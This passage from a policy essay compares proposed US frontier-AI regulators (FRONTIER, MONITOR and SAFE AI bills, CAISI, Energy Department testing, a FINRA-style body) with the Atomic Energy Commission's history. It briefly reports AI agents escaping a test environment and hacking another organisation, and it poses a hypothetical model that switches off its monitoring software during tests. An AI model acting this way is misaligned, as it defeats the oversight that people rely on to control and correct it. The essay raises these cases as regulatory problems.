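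Klyman and Piliero also see a sharp line between peaceful and military nuclear work, because a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade. AI has no such line, since the system that helps a chemist design a drug may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich thinks this contrast makes the nuclear case sound simpler than it was. Most disputes over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where the line lay, and governments had to negotiate it.

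In 1974, Congress could divide nuclear facilities between two agencies, giving civilian power stations to the NRC and leaving the bomb factories with ERDA. That line was negotiated, but it still helped. AI would be harder to divide by facility, because a soldier and an accountant may use the same model running in the same data centre. A civilian regulator of frontier AI would often be regulating the military's supplier, even if Congress did not want it to.

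### What the two have in common

In the 1950s the AEC's officials argued that a separate regulator could never recruit enough good scientists. People who understand frontier AI are also scarce, and most of them work for the companies. Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’* (CNN, August 2026) that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year. Its British counterpart had three times the staff. Ball thinks both bodies have recruited able people despite government pay, which suggests that the AEC's officials were too pessimistic. But a staff of 30 would be too small to divide among several agencies.

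The military is an important customer for AI, as it was for plutonium. In early 2026, Gold reported, the Pentagon declared Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to remove restrictions that stopped the military from using its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal court later ruled against the designation. Meanwhile, Anthropic was working closely with the White House. If one agency had both bought AI for the military and decided which safeguards the AI needed, the dispute would have taken place inside that agency, and a court would have been much less likely to hear about it.

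The United States is also in a race with China over AI, as it was with the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Gold found officials reluctant to set rules in case China got ahead. Presidents and members of Congress can put this pressure on any agency, however it is organised, but it is harder to resist for officials whose own job includes winning the race.

Some of the work is also secret. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only the government can properly test whether a model knows and might leak classified information. Some officials wanted the National Security Agency to do more of the testing, while others objected that its secrecy rules would complicate the work. The AEC had the same difficulty when it licensed reactors that used secret data.

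### What one agency would gain

The federal government in 2026 shows the problems with having nobody in charge of AI. Gold found that the White House's cyber office, the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the Pentagon all helped oversee it. In May, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. A few days later, the White House made CAISI delete the announcement because it would conflict with an order the president was planning. The Commerce Department also used an export ban to make Anthropic withdraw two models over fears that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic called this overblown, and the models later returned. A permanent regulator might have reached the same decision, but the company would have known whom to ask and what evidence to bring.

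Administration officials defend divided authority as right for a technology that affects so many industries. But Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* argues that piecemeal regulation by existing agencies does not amount to a national policy. Ball gives a practical reason for regulating developers as well as uses. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to respond to each one, but the developer might face no consequences.

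Ball nevertheless thinks a central regulator would become a chokepoint. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies all have reason to fear competition from AI, and each group could lobby the agency for rules to slow it down. The AEC had nearly the opposite problem, since the strongest pressure there was to build. Ball's scenario is closer to what critics say of the NRC. He also doubts that Congress would fund a good regulator, since it has underfunded the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on chips. That worry is reasonable, but several small regulators would need money too, and each would need its own experts.

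A better argument against a single agency is that outsiders such as Minnesota, the Environmental Protection Agency and a federal court often pushed the AEC to correct its mistakes. An agency with sole authority would not have faced this pressure and would probably have been worse as a result.

Most of the benefits of a single agency come from sharing experts, test results and secure computers, which agencies with separate leaders can also do. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks the comparison between AI and fission breaks down quickly, but still sees a use for some institutions that survive from the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy could test models in its laboratories for a regulator it did not control, much as ERDA did research for the NRC.

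### Three imaginary agencies

Suppose a company wants to release a new model. Testers suspect it could help a beginner break into a water company's computers, but their results are unclear, and a foreign rival is a few months behind. Three possible arrangements would handle the request differently.

The first is an agency that covers all AI and works only on safety. It could order more tests without harming any programme of its own, so it would have no reason to make Vance's bargain. But its leaders would also be responsible for medical scanners, hiring software and driverless cars, and might have little time for one difficult question about computer security. They would expect more blame for a disaster than for a delay. Of the three, this agency is the most exposed to lobbying by threatened professions, because it has power over every product they dislike.

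The second agency would regulate only frontier AI but would also have to promote it. Its staff would know the models well and would not have to deal with software used in hiring. But if it had lent the company government computers and promised Congress that American models would stay ahead, it would be in the position the AEC was in over the Detroit reactor, deciding on unclear evidence while its partner waited and its own reputation was at stake. It could separate its regulatory staff from its promotional staff, as the AEC did from 1957, which would help with decisions on individual models, but the same leaders would still set the general rules.

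In the third arrangement, each hazard has its own regulator. The computer security regulator would examine the suspected danger and could apply the same standard to ordinary hacking tools. But the company might also have to hand its model to a regulator for biological hazards and to several others. If five regulators split CAISI's staff evenly, each would have about six people.

A hazard might also be left with no agency responsible for it. In Colorado, state officials thought the AEC was in charge of radioactive mill waste, while the AEC thought the states were. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another organisation. A security body could investigate the break-in but might have no authority over how OpenAI trained and contained its agents.

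| Failure at the AEC | All AI, safety only | Frontier AI, promotion and regulation | One body per hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed open safety questions against its own programme (Detroit) | Avoids | Repeats | Avoids |
| Let developers decide which safety research got money (emergency cooling) | Avoids | Repeats, unless regulators control their own research | Avoids |
| Let weapons offices resist stricter civilian limits (1969) | Avoids, if it runs no military systems | Repeats, if it does military work | Mostly avoids |
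| Had leaders with little time for regulation | Repeats for frontier AI | Partly avoids | Avoids |
| Left a hazard with nobody in charge (mill waste) | Mostly avoids | Repeats for smaller models | Repeats |
| Could not control the same hazard from other sources (X-rays, warm rivers) | Repeats | Repeats | Avoids |

The AEC's record counts most heavily against an agency that both promotes and regulates frontier AI, even though that agency would cover much less than an agency for all AI. The objections to an agency for all AI are mostly about the variety of AI's uses, and the AEC never had to deal with such variety.

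Many people who want a single regulator have none of these three in mind. The campaign group ControlAI, for example, wants an independent agency outside the Commerce Department to enforce safety and security standards for frontier models. If Congress gave such an agency no promotional work and its own research budget, it would avoid the bargain the AEC made over Detroit. It would still depend on the companies for much of its knowledge, as the FAA depended on Boeing.

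## How current AI proposals divide the functions

Most of the serious AI bills before Congress in late 2026 would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, where ControlAI does not want it. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). None of the bills that would create a frontier AI regulator has become law.

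The main bills are similar in scope: they cover frontier AI, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act expressly left regulating AI's uses to others. The bills' sponsors disagree much more about functions, especially who tests a model, who writes the standard it must meet and who can stop its release.

### What CAISI does now

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, not Congress, created CAISI, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes, by renaming the government's AI Safety Institute in June 2025. He told the centre to write voluntary guidelines and, with companies' agreement, to test models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. He also made it the industry's main contact in government and told it to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by other countries. Guarding against foreign regulation is promotion, so CAISI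 already has both of the AEC's roles, although it is small and has no power over any company.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI is now officially CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the bills' sponsors and most commentators still use the old name. In November *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reported that the centre's staff had begun answering informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

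The White House has built a testing system around it. In June Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Officials finished a voluntary framework for these tests in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers. The AEC did better on this point because its licensing rules were public, so the unions in Detroit could at least argue about what they meant.

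In October Trump put a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, in charge of AI safety. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies that use AI, so the government's chief coordinator on AI safety also represents some of the AI industry's customers.

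The force relies on companies' promises. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House in September. In December they agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised this preference for working with companies over regulating them.

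Many safety groups disagree. Americans for Responsible Innovation signed a letter to Senate leaders asking that the government set binding standards itself and require independent audits (ARI, 2026). Common Cause, which once criticized the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, also signed.

### Why Commerce, and why not

A law dating from 1903 directs the Commerce Department to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce, a duty similar to the one Congress gave the AEC toward nuclear power in 1954. In July 2025, President Trump also told the department to set up a programme for exporting American AI. An AI regulator inside the department would report to the same secretary as the officials running that programme.

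There are still practical reasons to choose the Commerce Department. It already houses CAISI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose scientists specialise in measurement. It also has some experience restraining companies, because one of its bureaus decides whether they may export advanced chips. This shows that a department that promotes an industry can also refuse it something it badly wants. But the department restricts chip exports mostly to protect an American lead, and blocking an American company from releasing its best model could reduce that lead.

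#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it without him. In the July version (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would write the rules. The July text did not provide for the Senate to confirm the Under Secretary, whereas in 1974 the Senate insisted on confirming every member of the NRC. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticised how little the bill did to set up the new office. An earlier draft, summarised in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, would have established CAISI in law.

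Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an "independent verification organisation". The Under Secretary would license these verifiers but would not test models. Each large developer, rather than the government, would set its own risk thresholds in a published safety plan, which would have to meet minimum requirements. Representative Scott Peters, quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, called the bill targeted and praised its clear, uniform standards. The industry had complained about the auditing and data-sharing rules in the earlier draft.

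Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its risk of catastrophe. A safety reviewer would therefore have to form a view about how valuable the product is, much as Commissioner Vance did over the Detroit reactor. The AEC's defenders wanted a public body to do this weighing, but under the Act a private firm paid by the developer would do it first.

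The bill also has gaps in its scope. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the Federal Government", much as the 1954 Act exempted the AEC's own reactors from licensing. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds of computing power and money that bring a company under the law, but only Congress could lower them. As training becomes cheaper, a dangerous model might fall below them.

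#### MONITOR and SAFE AI

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing system, in which a company needs approval before it can release an advanced model. The Act also relies on outside verifiers. Schiff had argued in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he cited social media as a case where Congress had let technology companies regulate themselves.

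The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, gives the government more of the functions. Federal evaluators would work inside the companies and test a model before anyone, including the company's own staff, used it. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. In the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself". Celeste Maloy, the Republican, emphasised clear rules and an outside check on the companies' work.

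Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but think it has a serious weakness: most of it would not take effect for 18 months. They do not object to the Commerce Department's role, which is a little surprising, because it matters more who can stop a regulator from using its powers when those powers are strong.

Companies have circulated weaker proposals. OpenAI proposed mandatory testing by CAISI before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that CAISI could not block a model and that the company could release it if testing ran past a deadline. If CAISI lacked the budget to finish tests on time, companies could then release models without completing them. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked draft from Anthropic might make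 it even harder legally to stop a dangerous release.

### The AEC's descendant

Two other bills would use the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's laboratories and weapons work. The ATOMIC Act would have the department's laboratories test AI models for nuclear risks. This narrow job suits the laboratories because few people outside the weapons laboratories could tell whether a model's advice about a bomb was correct, and even fewer could legally discuss it.

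Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went much further in 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for advanced AI in general, partly to give Congress evidence for later rules. A company could not release a model until it met the programme's criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

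This proposal comes closest of all the American ones to rebuilding the AEC. Since November 2025 the Energy Department has also run the Genesis Mission, a presidential programme to speed up science with AI, and it works with AI companies on it. The department's staff could therefore have to decide whether to approve a model from a company whose help they need. Testing models only for nuclear dangers would reduce this conflict of interest, particularly if the laboratories only report their findings and another body decides whether a model can be released.

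### A body the industry pays for

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for frontier AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, including deception. Review would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days after the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was studying a similar plan, developed with Bessent's involvement.

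Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy set this out in the Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised the government's standards institute on AI. All three think the model could work, but they compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated. FINRA tries to address this conflict of interest by having more public governors than industry ones on its board.

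The proposal would separate three functions from the start. People funded entirely from outside the industry would define what counts as safe, industry money would pay for shared testing tools, and evaluation would be separate from both. Congress divided the functions differently in 1974. The proposed division protects against capture by the industry, which is the likelier danger in a body the companies pay for, but not against pressure from a president who wants a model released. The proposal also raises concerns about secrecy. A body with early access to every company's models would be an attractive target for spies, and its discoveries might be so sensitive that it became an annex of the intelligence agencies.

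### A commission, or a department

In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a body more like the NRC. He suggests five members because he thinks a group deliberates more and hears more points of view. The commission could write rules, investigate, fine companies and issue emergency orders. He is unsure whether it should license models or take its funding from AI companies. Representative Ro Khanna has also called for a commission modeled on nuclear regulation.

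Sunstein would like the commission to be independent but doubts that Congress can still make it so after the Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals. A president could instead publicly promise to remove members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, though breaking it might be embarrassing. His list does not mention who would test models, and it neither gives the commission a duty to promote AI nor rules one out. Leaving that duty open matters because having five commissioners did not prevent the AEC's conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power.

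A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine *Reason* objected that the ban would criminalize some of today's AI. Like the AEC, the department would be named after a technology, but its main task would be to enforce a ban, and it would have no industry to promote. If Congress later told it to support the AI that remained legal, it would resemble the AEC much more closely. Stanciuc (2026) reported in September, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that neither this bill nor its rivals in the Senate had a date for a vote.

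### The European AI Office

The European Union has already combined regulation and promotion in its AI Office, which was founded in 2024 and is part of the European Commission's directorate for digital policy. Under the EU's AI Act, the office supervises companies that make general-purpose AI models. It also supports European AI research and encourages businesses to adopt the technology. It has separate units for safety, regulation and innovation under one director, which is roughly the arrangement the AEC adopted in 1957.

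The office can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the makers of these models, and it can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies do not need permission to release a model.

Supporters of combining safety and promotion argue that the two help each other because people will adopt AI faster if they trust it. Senator Anderson believed much the same about nuclear power. The argument is reasonable over the long run, but it is least helpful in the weeks before a launch.

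The conflict in Brussels is probably milder than the AEC's, however, because most of the companies whose models the office supervises are American, while the ones it wants to help are European. Critics might therefore accuse the office of being too harsh on foreign companies more often than of being too lenient. The French company Mistral is an exception, because it is both supervised by the office and one of Europe's main hopes in AI. There are also signs that the goal of promoting AI is affecting the rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, partly to lighten the burden on business.

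### Who would do what

In the table, "not stated" means that the text, outline or summary used for that row does not settle the point. The FRONTIER row is based on the July version.

| Proposal | Who promotes AI | Who tests | Who sets rules | Who can stop a release | Defence use | Whom the head answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | Commerce and the White House | CAISI | White House, in an unpublished framework | No formal power in the framework; Commerce has used export controls | Intelligence chief leads the task force | Commerce Secretary; informally the White House |
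| FRONTIER | Commerce | Verifiers hired by companies | Under Secretary sets minimums; companies set thresholds | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Lawful federal activity excluded | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR | Commerce | Independent verifiers | New regulator in Commerce | The regulator, by refusing approval | Not stated | Not stated |
| SAFE AI | Commerce | Government evaluators inside companies | The government, partly through CAISI | Commerce Secretary | Not stated | Not stated |
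| Energy Department testing | Energy, through its science programmes | Energy; under ATOMIC, for nuclear risks only | Energy sets test criteria (Hawley–Blumenthal) | No release until criteria are met (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Energy designs nuclear weapons | Energy Secretary |
| FINRA-style body | Not stated | The body | Not stated | Nobody at first; later, review is a condition of release | Not stated | Its board, probably under the SEC |
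| Sunstein's commission | Not stated | Not stated | The commission | The commission, in an emergency | Possible duty to consult the Defense Secretary | The president, in practice |
| Department of AI | Not stated | Not stated | Congress, through the ban | The ban itself | Not stated | The president |
| European AI Office | The office | The office or its experts | The Commission | The Commission, after release | Outside the AI Act | The Commission's digital directorate |

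The defence column has the most gaps. Sponsors have thought a good deal about how a model might help terrorists, but much less about how a regulator would oversee a model that its own government wants to use.

### A failed test three weeks before release

Suppose a large company plans to release a model in three weeks. The president has promised it to an allied government as part of the AI export programme, which the Commerce Secretary runs. Then the model fails a safety test. In several trials it switches off the software that monitors it and carries on working.

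Under the July FRONTIER Act, the verifier that the company hired finds the failure and must decide whether it is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending danger that the model will contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. If the verifier finds such a risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. If it decides that the model is only badly protected, it can recommend improvements, but the emergency procedure does not begin.

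The verifier has a reason to be lenient, because the company pays it and may not hire it again. But it can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to be poorly protected, unless it reported the problem and recommended a suitable remedy.

Suppose it refers the case on the third day and the Secretary acts the next day. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order can then hold the model for 45 days, and a final order, which needs a written finding, can hold it for another 90. The Secretary could therefore delay the release by about four months before having to make a fresh finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and then go to court.

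But the Secretary may also do nothing, which is the design's greatest weakness. Congress would receive each order, but the summary includes no duty to explain a decision not to issue one. No other federal official could restrict the model on the same grounds, because the bill makes this procedure the only one. State attorneys general who had signed up for reports could learn of the referral, which would make it harder to ignore the referral quietly, but they could not stop the release.

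Under the SAFE AI Act, federal evaluators would probably find the problem sooner, since they would test the model before the company's staff began using it. At that point, there might not yet be a release date or a promise to an ally. The AEC's reviewers did not have that advantage at Detroit. The model would also have failed a government standard, so the Secretary could not dismiss the result as one private firm's opinion. The company might prefer to wait, because it would be liable for unintended harm the model did to others.

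If the company went ahead anyway, the Secretary would again have to choose between blocking the model and keeping the president's promise. Hashim and colleagues say only that the Secretary could block a model, so a Secretary who wanted the release might choose not to.

Under a licence requirement like the MONITOR Act's, a model stays off the market if officials hesitate, and an official pressed to release it would have to sign an approval with the failed test on file. A commission like Sunstein's would need several members to sign, and any member who refused could say why, as Thomas Murray did over the Detroit reactor. A clause letting the company release the model after a deadline would undo both arrangements.
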